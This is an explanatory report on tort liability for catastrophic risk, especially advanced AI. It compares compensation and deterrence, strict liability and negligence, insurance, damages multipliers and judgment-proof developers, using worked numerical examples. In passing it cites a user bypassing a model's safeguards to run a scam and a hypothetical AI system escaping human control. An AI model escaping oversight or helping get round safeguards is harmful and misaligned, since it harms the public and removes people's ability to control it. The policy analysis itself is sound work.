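# Liability for Catastrophic Risk: Compensating Victims or Preventing the Harm

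## What is liability for, and which parts of it can be changed?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one causes to others. Lawmakers can design it mainly to compensate victims, or mainly to make people who run dangerous activities take more care. For ordinary accidents, such as car crashes and falls from faulty ladders, much the same rules serve both purposes. This is harder for catastrophic risks, where the possible harm is so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. A nuclear meltdown is the standard example, and legal scholars now debate whether the law should treat advanced AI the same way.

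### What a tort claim is

Most liability for accidents comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Torts include careless injury, battery, trespass and defamation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes how a claim works in countries whose law descends from England's, including the United States. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company that allegedly did the wrong (the defendant), whereas the state brings a criminal case. The two need not have had any prior dealings. A plaintiff who wins usually gets damages, which the defendant pays to the plaintiff rather than to the state. Occasionally a court orders the defendant to stop the activity instead.

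The plaintiff only has to show that each part of the claim is more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the United States a jury hears the case, while in other countries a judge usually does. Most cases settle before trial, so much of the effect of liability rules comes from what each side expects a court would decide.

The most common claim is negligence, which makes someone liable only for failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell short of it, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was of the kind the duty exists to prevent. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant's own abilities. In the leading case, a farmer knew that his hayrick might catch fire, tried to reduce the danger and made it worse.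 The hayrick caught fire, and the fire spread to a neighbour's cottages. The court held the farmer liable even though it accepted that he had done his best.

Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, describes two forms. Commercial sellers are liable for injuries from defective products, and anyone who carries out an "abnormally dangerous" activity is liable for the harm that results. The standard examples of such activities are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, both of which the law professor Gabriel Weil uses in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024). The owner of a tiger that bites someone is liable even if the cage was well built.

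Weil also points out that negligence cases usually examine only a few of the defendant's choices. If a driver runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. By the same reasoning, he argues, an AI developer that ran all the usual safety tests before releasing a model would probably owe nothing if a user then got round the safeguards and ran a huge internet scam. When an accident is nobody's fault, the injurer bears the loss under strict liability and the victim bears it under negligence, as Jules Coleman notes in *Structure of Tort Law*.

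These rules already apply to AI companies. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare in 2024, point out that companies owe a general duty of care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. That duty covers careless development, storage or release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to remain the main law governing these models in the United States until legislators pass stronger safety regulation. American courts have begun to hear the first suits over them. But *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

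### What liability is for

The obvious purpose of liability is to pay victims. This report uses "the compensation aim" to mean the view that a liability regime should be judged by whether victims get paid fully, fairly and quickly. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that compensation could not be the point of tort law, because tort law is so bad at it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, tort disputes take time and money, and victims get paid only if their injurer was at fault and has money. Someone who breaks a leg falling off a ladder has the same hospital bill as someone hit by a careless driver. Holmes proposed that everyone carry their own insurance. New Zealand went further and replaced negligence suits for personal injury with a public scheme. Holmes's argument is strong, and it gives a lawmaker who cares only about compensation good reason to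 look beyond liability.

On the deterrence view, a liability regime should be judged by how far it reduces harm at reasonable cost. Richard Posner, a judge and a founder of the economic study of law, recalls in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005) that economists once asked only how best to compensate accident victims. In the early 1960s Ronald Coase and Guido Calabresi pointed out that the law also affects how people behave before an accident. A company that must pay for the harm it does will internalise the risk, meaning that it takes into account the expected cost of the danger it imposes on others. It will spend more on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. On this account, paying the victim matters mainly because, as Posner explains, it gives victims a reason to sue, which makes them a kind of private enforcement agency. He also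 cites studies finding that negligence liability reduces accidents, including car accidents, though he calls that body of research small. It covers everyday risks, where accidents and payouts are frequent enough to measure.

Some philosophers think both aims miss what a tort case is about. Ernest Weinrib objects that economists give one reason for making the defendant pay and another for letting the plaintiff collect, but neither explains why this defendant owes this plaintiff. Coleman objects similarly. They propose corrective justice instead, in which the defendant has wronged this particular plaintiff and so must put that wrong right. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky agree that the wrong is done to a particular person, but not that the remedy is meant to put it right. In their theory of civil recourse, the state has forbidden people to take revenge and therefore owes them a lawful way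 to act against whoever wronged them. Damages are what the victim may demand, even where no sum could repair the loss, as with the death of a child.

These theories explain the shape of a lawsuit better than the economic account does. They are less helpful for drafting a statute about disasters that have not happened yet, because they start from a wrong that one party has already done to another. In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Coleman writes that Calabresi replaced the old question of whether A should compensate B with the question of what society should do about accidents, and Coleman regrets the change. A law on catastrophic AI risk has to answer the new question either way, but justice can still limit the answer. Calabresi called justice a "veto or constraint" on cost reduction, in a passage that Geistfeld quotes in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts* (2014).

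Calabresi's own scheme, from his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, is the most useful tool for keeping the aims apart. He divided the cost of accidents into three:

- Primary costs are the harm that accidents do, together with the expense of avoiding them.
- Secondary costs are the costs of bearing the losses that remain. A bill that would ruin one family does much less damage when an insurer spreads it over thousands of customers.
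- Tertiary costs are those of running the system, such as courts, lawyers and claims offices.

Deterrence concerns primary costs and compensation mainly secondary ones, and pursuing either can waste money on administration. Posner objects to calling a victim's unpaid loss a "cost." He says that money moving from an insurance pool to a victim is a transfer, and that the only real cost is that of running the insurance. This is right as accounting, but a legislature may well care who ends up destitute even if the sums cancel out.

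A rule can do well on one of these costs and badly on another. Suppose a company could spend $150,000 to remove a 1% chance of a $10 million accident. The expected harm is $100,000, so the precaution costs more than it saves, and a company that can pay its debts will skip it under either strict liability or negligence. If the accident happens, the victims recover $10 million under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because under Posner's test it is not careless to skip a precaution that costs more than the expected harm it prevents.

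Courts have long been ambivalent about liability insurance, as Abraham (2005) describes in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*. A defendant with insurance is more likely to be able to pay victims but has less to fear from a lawsuit, which invites moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers can counter moral hazard by charging riskier customers more. Nineteenth-century judges already knew that insurers could do this, but Abraham finds that writers on tort were so occupied with compensation that they did little with the idea for decades.

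Workers' compensation pays injured employees regardless of fault, but whether it also prevents injuries is disputed. Calabresi believed it had cut workplace accidents enormously. Posner answers that it is unclear whether it made any systematic difference, and that it may even have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful.

### The parts a legislator can set

Liability involves separate choices, and a legislature can change one without changing the others. Seven of them matter for catastrophic risk.

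- The standard of fault is the test for owing anything at all. The main options are negligence and strict liability.
- Who is liable: a dangerous AI system may pass from the company that trained it to another that adapted it and a third that sold it. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable party, which then recovers shares from the others. Under channelling, the law places all legal responsibility for a kind of accident on one designated party.
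- A liability cap is a legal ceiling on what a liable party must pay for one event.
- Compulsory insurance is a legal duty to hold liability cover of a set amount before carrying on an activity.
- The measure of damages is the rule for working out the sum. Compensatory damages match the loss the victim suffered. Punitive damages come on top, to punish or deter, and American courts ordinarily require malice or recklessness before they award them.
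- Who receives the money: by default the injured person does, punitive damages included. A statute could send part of the award to a public fund. The defendant's bill would stay the same, though victims would have less reason to sue.
- Who pays the excess: losses above the cap, or above what the defendant owns, stay with the victims unless the government provides a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private parties cover.

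How each part of liability should be set depends on what liability is meant to achieve. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested that the Price-Anderson Act might be a good model for AI. This 1957 American law caps the liability of nuclear operators, requires them to insure up to the cap and leaves the public to bear any losses above it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that such a model makes sense only if liability is primarily a way to compensate victims. If the aim is to reduce catastrophic risk, he argued, AI developers should pay for the worst outcomes themselves or through private insurers. He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been far worse.

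Weil's remark is a conditional, so one can ask both whether a cap is good for victims and how much it reduces safety. Weil grants that regulators know how to make reactors safe, which makes reactor safety less dependent on liability. He thinks nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for AI, so the incentive that a cap removes would be harder to replace.

### Risks that nobody can insure

The AI disasters in this debate are physical and very large. Weil's examples are a model that helps someone launch a bioweapon attack or shut down a major city's power grid, and a system that escapes human control. He also accepts that foreign governments might hack into a lab no matter what precautions it took. Tort law does not cover some other harms, however large. Nobody could sue, for instance, over election interference by AI, or over one lab's release of technical details that led a rival to rush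 out an unsafe product.

An uninsurable risk is a risk of harm too large for any company or private insurer to pay for. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to sue. A lesser disaster might still stop the courts from working, and in a much smaller one the damages could still exceed what anyone can pay. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. Filan compares this with the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use when they weigh the cost of safety rules. Economists get such figures from the extra pay people want for taking small risks. For example, someone who asks $500 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is in effect valuing a life at $5 million.

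At the $10 million per death that regulators assume, the largest insurance policies would cover about 1,000 deaths. A million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a thousand times the limit. Courts tend to award somewhat less per death, so the policies would cover slightly more deaths than that, but still on the order of 1,000.

How large a disaster can be insured is an open question, as Weil says. His academic paper put the limit at $1 trillion, a hundred times the size of the policies he describes. A $100 billion disaster, perhaps 10,000 deaths, is therefore insurable by the paper's limit but not by the size of those policies. Weil would start with a low figure and let companies prove that they can buy more cover.

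The expected cost of a catastrophic risk can be far smaller than the loss if the catastrophe happens. Weil imagines a company deploying a system with a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $2 billion, which a large company could pay. But an ordinary claim for damages arises only after the harm has happened, when the loss is $1 trillion.

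## When do compensation and deterrence call for the same rule?

Companies can pay in full for most of the accidents they cause, and for those accidents one rule can often both compensate victims and encourage safety. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell explains why in the standard model he sets out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). The model also makes it easier to see where the two aims start to call for different rules.

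### How much care to take

Suppose a firm spends x on care. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The total cost to society is the care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. In Shavell's example the harm is 100 and the firm has three options:

| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
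|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2.

With no liability, the firm would spend nothing on care. Under strict liability, with damages equal to the harm, the firm bears the costs in the last column, so it chooses moderate care without being told to. Those damages also compensate victims in full. Higher or lower damages would lead the firm to choose the wrong level of care and victims to receive the wrong amount. If damages were only 50, taking no care would cost the firm 7.5 and moderate care 8, so it would take none, and victims would recover half their loss. If damages were 200, high care would be cheapest for the firm, at 22 against 23 for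 moderate, so it would overspend on safety, and victims would receive twice what they lost.

This result assumes that the firm knows the risks and minimises its expected costs, that courts measure harm correctly, that every victim collects, and that the firm can pay. A firm that cannot pay raises a separate problem, but compensation and deterrence can call for different rules even when the firm can pay, because many victims never collect.

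### The Hand formula

A court deciding a negligence case needs a way to judge how much care is enough. Judge Learned Hand (1947) gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 two men from a tug in New York Harbor cast off a line between two rows of moored barges. One row broke loose, and a barge called the Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the Anna C afloat, but the bargee, who was supposed to look after it, had left the evening before, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

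Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so the court thought it fair to expect someone aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

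Posner's test, which lets a firm skip a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents, is the same formula. If a court applies it to the table one step at a time, it will require moderate care, which costs 3 and prevents 5 in expected harm, but not high care, which costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. A firm that takes moderate care then spends 3 and owes victims nothing, while one that takes no care faces expected damages of 15. The firm will therefore take moderate care, as it would under strict liability. Shavell doubts that judges do this arithmetic. He thinks they weigh risk against burden roughly, mostly by their sense of fairness, and reach a similar result.

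Victims still do worse under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing for accidents that happen despite its care. If safety depended only on how much care firms take, a legislator could choose strict liability to compensate victims without weakening deterrence.

In practice strict liability may also produce better care, because a court applying it only has to measure the harm. A court applying negligence must also find out what the firm did and decide what it should have done, and some kinds of care are hard to check. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Drivers who must pay for every accident have reason to look, even if a court could not find out whether they did. An AI company makes many decisions that are also hard to check, such as how long its engineers spend investigating an odd test result.

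### How much of the activity to do

Risk depends on how much people engage in an activity as well as how carefully they do it. A careful driver who drives twice as far will hit about twice as many people. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that strict liability, unlike negligence, makes injurers take their amount of activity into account.

Shavell's later work gives a numerical example in which each round of an activity costs 3 in care and still causes 10 in expected harm, for a total of 13. The first round is worth 40 to the person doing it, the second another 20 and the third another 9. Stopping after two rounds is best for society, since the third costs 13 and brings only 9. Under strict liability, the injurer pays the full 13 for each round and stops after two. Under negligence, an injurer who takes care pays only the 3 and goes on to the third round.

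Businesses pass this error on through their prices. In Shavell's 1980 example, careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and passengers take too many rides. The equivalent choices for an AI developer are how many powerful models to train, and how soon and how widely to release them. As Weil noted, courts rarely consider these choices in negligence cases.

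The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more when an activity remains dangerous even after everyone has taken reasonable care. It matters little for mowing a lawn and a good deal for blasting. If reasonable care makes AI models nearly safe, negligence would work almost as well as strict liability. But if nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models safe, the decision whether to build them may matter more than any precaution their developers take.

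Shavell also found limits to the case for strict liability. Negligence works well when the victims are customers who know the risk, because they count it as part of the price and buy less. Strict liability can also lead victims to do too much of a risky activity. Pedestrians who cross the road carefully, for example, have no reason to walk less, because drivers will pay for their injuries. Shavell proved that no rule based only on how careful people were and how much harm resulted can get both injurers and victims to do the right amount. This is a real difficulty for a bank that loses money when its AI agent goes wrong, since the bank chose to install it, but a minor one for people who live near a power station that someone attacks with the help of AI.

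### When victims never collect

Many injured people never sue. They may not know who hurt them, or a lawsuit may cost more than it would bring in. If a company pays for only half the injuries it causes, damages equal to the harm will make it act as though the harm were half as large.

The usual remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the chance of having to pay, so that damages for a harm of h are h/q. For a $10,000 harm and an even chance of paying, damages are $20,000 and the expected payment is again $10,000. *Deterrence and Damages*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls this the multiplier principle and notes that judges, especially those who know some economics, have begun to accept it as a possible reason for punitive damages.

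Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the principle by arguing that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts look instead at how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. On Polinsky and Shavell's view, a wealthy company that is openly reckless should usually pay only compensatory damages, but it should pay more if its victims would struggle to trace the harm. They allow an exception for malicious acts, where the wrongdoer enjoys doing harm. They also doubt that punitive damages punish companies well, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees at fault.

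The aim of compensating victims doesn't support the multiplier. Suppose a company's product injures four people, each of whom loses $10,000, and only one sues. The multiplier makes the company pay $40,000, exactly the harm it did. But the victim who sued gets all of it and the other three get nothing. Someone who cared mainly about compensating victims would rather make it easier for the other three to claim.

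For AI, the multiplier would matter most for small, scattered harms. A person who loses money to a scammer with a cloned voice will rarely learn which company's model made the recording. When a city's power grid goes down, investigators have strong reason to find out how. But some large harms may also be hard to trace. Investigators might identify the people who released a pathogen without ever learning which chatbot had helped them. The multiplier also addresses only harms that have happened, so punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened need a separate justification.

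### Paying one sum and receiving another

The multiplier looks unfair mainly because the plaintiff receives whatever the defendant pays. The law can instead set the two amounts separately. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) studies systems in which the government keeps the difference when the defendant pays more than the plaintiff receives, and makes it up when the defendant pays less.

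Polinsky and Che start from an ordinary system, in which the plaintiff receives what the defendant pays. If the defendant has to pay more, it takes more care. The plaintiff's award can then be lowered, so that fewer people sue, until the defendant is only as careful as before. Suppose damages are $100,000 and 60% of victims sue, so the defendant expects to pay $60,000 per accident. If the payment rises to $150,000 and the award falls until only 40% sue, the defendant still expects to pay $60,000. Leaving legal fees aside, its incentive to take care is unchanged, but there are a third fewer lawsuits. They conclude that the defendant should pay as much as possible, up to a limit set by its wealth or by fairness.

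Some American states already split punitive damages between the plaintiff and the state or public funds. In 1991 winning plaintiffs kept 67% in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in certain circumstances, 25% in Iowa. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2004) discusses a complication that Kahan and Tuckman had raised, which is that the amount each side stands to win or lose also affects how much it spends on the case. A defendant facing higher damages will probably hire more lawyers, which would use up some of the savings.

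Polinsky and Che's main proposal leaves victims worse off, since fewer of them sue and those who do receive less. But the best award for deterrence can also be higher than the defendant's payment. Once that payment has reached its limit, only more lawsuits can make the defendant more careful. For a very large harm, it may be worth having the government subsidize awards to encourage more people to sue. Polinsky and Che warn that people might then invent injuries to collect the subsidy.

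Shavell also argues for separating the two sums because the amount a company must face to take enough care can differ greatly from the amount a victim would choose to insure. In his example, a company may need to face liability of $2 million for a child's death if it is to take enough care. But parents rarely buy much insurance on a child's life, because money would not replace the child, and these parents might want only $10,000 for the funeral. He suggests that the company pay the parents $10,000 and the state a fine of $1.99 million, which would allow lower taxes. On the economic argument alone, this split serves both compensation and deterrence better than any single sum could. But many people would find it repugnant, and a philosopher who sees damages as what a wrongdoer owes to a particular victim would also object.

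### Compensation without lawsuits

No-fault schemes separate compensation from deterrence completely. *No-Fault Compensation in New Zealand* (Bismark and Paterson, 2006) describes a scheme in which the government pays patients injured by medical treatment. In return, patients give up the right to sue, except in rare cases of reckless conduct. Claims typically settle within a few months.

Insurance is a much cheaper way to pay victims than liability. Shavell cites many American studies which found that delivering a dollar to a victim through the courts costs another dollar or more in legal and other expenses. For ordinary accident insurance, the cost is sometimes below ten cents. About 86% of Americans already had health insurance when he was writing. He concluded that victims would be about as well off without liability, and that its real purpose today must therefore be to reduce risk.

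It is less certain whether accidents become more common without injury suits. Harrison (2013), in *Evidence-free Policy*, opposed an Australian proposal to replace them with a compulsory government scheme, arguing that both theory and evidence point to more accidents under no-fault. Research on Quebec found higher road death rates under its no-fault system. In New Zealand, road deaths fell after the no-fault scheme began in 1974, but the government had cut speed limits a few months earlier because of the oil crisis, so the fall is weak evidence either way.

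In medicine, the threat of lawsuits may even make harm harder to prevent. *New Zealand's no-fault approach to medical injury cases* summarises research by Julie Fitzjohn, who argues that fear of lawsuits makes doctors less open about mistakes. A no-fault system could help hospitals learn what went wrong.

This evidence transfers poorly to AI companies. Drivers can die in their own crashes, and doctors can lose their licences, so both have strong reasons to be careful even without liability. An AI developer whose product mostly endangers strangers may have fewer. Developers also lose the incentive that liability gave them if taxpayers fund the scheme, but keep much of it if they pay in proportion to the harm their products do.

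In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Kyle Logue proposes something close to the second version. Enterprise liability is strict liability for the harm that a business's operations cause. Logue would replace state tort suits with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, but only for some kinds of AI and only under certain conditions. An agency would decide claims and pay fixed benefits for both financial loss and pain and suffering. Logue expects this scheme to deter harm better than negligence liability would. For AI that gives financial or legal advice, he would keep existing tort law and the special duties that advisers owe their clients.

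### Paying twice for the same insurance

The cost of compensating people through lawsuits is also the basis of Mark Geistfeld's argument against strict liability for AI in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). Geistfeld leads the drafting of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, and American judges often consult the institute's summaries of tort law.

Like many tort scholars, he starts from the view that AI systems are so opaque that victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect. The standard response is to make the companies that sell AI strictly liable, so that they bear the full cost of injuries and their liability insurers pay the victims. But many victims already have their own insurance, such as health insurance. Two policies would then cover the same medical bills, and customers would pay for the second through higher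 prices. Strict liability could therefore make AI safer and still leave people worse off, if the extra insurance cost more than the added safety was worth.

Shavell's figures give a rough idea of the size of the problem. Suppose AI products cause $10 million a year in medical bills that health insurance already covers. Health insurers spend about $11 million, including administration. Under strict liability, AI companies and their insurers would spend around $20 million more, half of it on legal and other costs. If the health insurers could reclaim their $10 million from the victims' awards, as they sometimes can, the net increase would be closer to $10 million. Strict liability suits might also be cheaper than average, since nobody has to argue about fault. Even so, the companies would have to prevent many injuries to justify the expense.

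Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because many existing policies already cover it without mentioning AI. They also expect specialist cover to grow as cyber insurance did, into what is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. This does not answer Geistfeld's complaint about the cost of a second policy. A better answer is again to separate what victims receive from what injurers pay. Shavell points out that insured victims need only the part of the loss that their own policy leaves uncovered, while the injurer must still pay for all of it. The state could collect the rest as a fine, which would keep the incentive and end the double payment, though the courts would still be expensive.

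The argument is much weaker for disasters, because there is less insurance to duplicate. Health plans pay medical bills and life insurance mostly replaces lost earnings, but both pay far less than the $10 million per death that American regulators assume. In Shavell's example of the child, the funeral costs that parents might insure are only half of one per cent of what the company should pay. The argument also concerns customers who pay higher prices for protection they already have, but many victims of a large AI accident would never have bought the product. The benefit of deterrence could also be very large, since preventing even one disaster might save thousands of lives.

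So Geistfeld has a good case against strict liability for every injury involving AI, but not against strict liability limited to the most dangerous models and the largest harms. Such a narrow rule would also produce few claims, and therefore little duplicate insurance.

### Should AI developers be strictly liable?

In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, the legal scholar Anat Lior describes three approaches to AI liability. Some would treat AI as a product and ask whether it was defective, others would apply ordinary negligence, and others would apply strict liability. Lior favours strict liability but concedes that this view is not popular at the moment.

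The best argument for strict liability is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care for a frontier model should consist of. Weil points out that courts don't have to decide this under strict liability. He also argues that negligence requires developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, whereas a developer that must pay for harm even when it was careful has a reason to look for better ones. That matters because the established practices may not be good enough. A tax on risk would also work in principle, as it does for greenhouse gases, where the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is roughly known. But nobody can put a price in advance on a particular decision by an AI lab, and harm from AI is often easier to trace to the system that caused it than climate damage is to a particular emitter.

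Existing law may not go that far. American courts generally reserve strict liability of this kind for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks the second requirement is a mistake. It is hard to defend on the deterrence view, since a dangerous activity does not become safer when more people take it up. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Whether it remains highly dangerous even with reasonable care is a harder question. Weil believes it does, but admits that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation." A legislature could settle the matter with a statute.

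The main policy objection to strict liability is that it would slow useful innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* says that software companies have long been largely protected from lawsuits, because most tort claims concern physical harm and careful programming is hard to define. It warns that tort liability could bring the industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt."

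Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only those projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. This holds if the developer receives all the benefits, but it usually does not. Suppose a model would bring the world $10 billion in benefits and $3 billion in expected harm, but the developer can earn only $2 billion from it. The world would gain from its release, but a strictly liable developer would shelve it. Weil accepts that AI may benefit people who never pay for it, and proposes subsidising those benefits directly through grants, tax credits or prizes. Congress has already spent billions this way.

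Direct subsidies are better targeted, but they depend on a government that can recognise the benefits and will pay for them. The effect of liability also depends on how much it costs developers to reduce the risk. If $500 million of safety work would cut the expected harm in the example from $3 billion to $1 billion, the strictly liable developer would do the work, release the model and still make $500 million. Without liability, it would have no financial reason to do the work. Relief from liability is also an odd way to encourage innovation, because it is worth most to the developers whose products do the most harm.

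## What happens to safety when the harm exceeds what a company can pay?

The standard model assumes that a firm can pay for whatever harm it does. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and companies that cannot pay the full damages they owe. They are called judgment-proof, and the damages they cannot pay have no effect on their decisions. Someone with $30,000 loses the same $30,000 whether the bill is $100,000 or $1 million. Shavell also imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is thinking of building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it should not build, and then spend too little on running it safely.

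### How limited assets weaken the incentive

A firm that can pay for the harm h chooses the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of the harm. If its assets A are smaller than h, it minimises x + p(x)A instead, and so ignores any harm above A. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that, in practice, a firm's solvency limits its liability even where the law sets no limit.

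Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. It could halve that risk to 0.1% by spending $300 million. This would reduce expected harm by $1 billion, more than three times the cost. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so halving the risk saves it $50 million in expected damages. If it cares only about its own costs, it won't spend the $300 million.

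Limited assets also distort the decision whether to release the model at all. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer counts it as $100 million, which is 0.2% of what it owns. It would therefore release a model that earned it $200 million.

The developer may also work on the wrong risks. Suppose it can afford to remove either a 0.2% chance of a $50 billion accident or a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion one. Removing the risk of the larger accident is worth ten times as much to society, because it prevents $1 billion in expected harm rather than $100 million. But it is worth half as much to the developer, because either accident would bankrupt it and the larger one is half as likely.

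The developer is also unlikely to buy enough insurance by choice. At these odds, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover, if anyone sold it, would be $2 billion. The developer's own expected loss is only $100 million, so the other $1.9 billion would pay for losses it would not have borne. Shavell shows that a firm in this position buys cover only if it is averse to risk and its assets are large enough. This is one reason some scholars want to make insurance compulsory.

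### Strict liability or negligence?

Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution reduces the developer's chance of losing everything from 0.2% to 0.1%, so it is worth the price only if the developer has at least $300 billion to lose. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the same $300 million eliminates the 0.2% chance, and a developer with $150 billion will pay it. This assumes that courts would find a developer negligent for skipping the precaution and clear one that took it.

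Shavell proved that firms start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. The gap is wider for precautions that remove only a small part of the risk. For example, a $60 million test that cuts the risk from 0.2% to 0.18% avoids $200 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, a developer again needs at least $300 billion in assets to have a financial reason to run the test, but under negligence it needs only $30 billion.

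Victims fare very differently under the two rules. This is what happens with the $300 million precaution if the $1 trillion disaster occurs:

| Developer's assets | Takes the precaution under strict liability? | Victims receive | Takes the precaution under negligence? | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | No | $50 billion | No | $50 billion |
| $200 billion | No | $200 billion | Yes | Nothing |
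| $400 billion | Yes | About $400 billion | Yes | Nothing |

For the developer with $200 billion, compensating victims and deterring harm require different rules. Under strict liability, victims recover a fifth of their losses but the risk stays at 0.2%, while under negligence the risk is halved but victims recover nothing. Changing the damages can't remove this trade-off, because every dollar a careful developer must pay reduces what it gains by being careful.

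This complicates the usual case for strict liability, which is partly that it discourages firms from doing too much of a dangerous activity. That advantage nearly disappears when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Under strict liability, the developer with $200 billion skips the precaution and counts the risk as a $400 million cost. Under negligence, it pays $300 million for the precaution and ignores the remaining risk. Under either rule, it would release a model that earned it $500 million, although the true cost of releasing the model is $1.3 billion even with the precaution.

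The other usual argument for strict liability, that courts don't need to know what reasonable care is, still holds when a developer can't pay for all the harm. If there is only an even chance that a court would find the developer negligent for skipping the precaution, then under negligence the developer needs $300 billion in assets before it has enough reason to take the precaution, just as it does under strict liability. If nobody outside the company knows that the precaution exists, negligence gives no reason to take it. So negligence works better for a developer of middling wealth when the right precautions are well known and easy to check, such as locking up a model's files, but it is worse at getting developers to look for precautions that nobody has thought of yet. Neither rule gives the developer with $50 billion enough reason to take the precaution.

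### Can a firm with too little money be too careful?

Shavell assumed that care takes effort, such as watching the road while driving, rather than money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered care that costs money and found that under strict liability a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little. It may take too much because victims can't collect money the firm has spent on safety. If an accident would take everything the firm has left, a dollar spent on care costs it nothing when the accident happens, because it would have lost that dollar regardless.

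A small firm might have $8 million and a 50% chance of causing $9 million of harm. Spending $1 million on a precaution would reduce the chance to 40%. That prevents only $900,000 of expected harm, so the precaution is not worth its cost. The firm would still buy it, because its expected loss would fall from $4 million to $3.8 million, which is the $1 million it spends plus a 40% chance of losing its remaining $7 million. A firm that could pay for both the precaution and the full harm would not buy it.

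Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, show that very poor firms take too little care, and that care increases with wealth until it exceeds the right level. Once a firm can pay in full, its care falls back to that level. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that firms take more care under strict liability than under negligence when care costs money. But the extra care can be excessive, and Miceli and Segerson find that negligence leads firms to the right level of care over a wider range of wealth.

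Beard's result matters little for catastrophes because they are so unlikely. A dollar of care effectively costs the firm a dollar times the chance that no accident happens, which is 60 cents when the chance of an accident is 40% and 99.9 cents when it is 0.1%. Correcting the main example for this lowers the assets needed under strict liability from $300 billion to $299.7 billion.

### What a trillion-dollar company can pay

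A leading AI developer's high market value does not guarantee that it could pay for a catastrophe. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and the share price depends on the profits investors expect in future. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It had opened that day at $2.01 trillion and lost some $260 billion by the close, without any accident.

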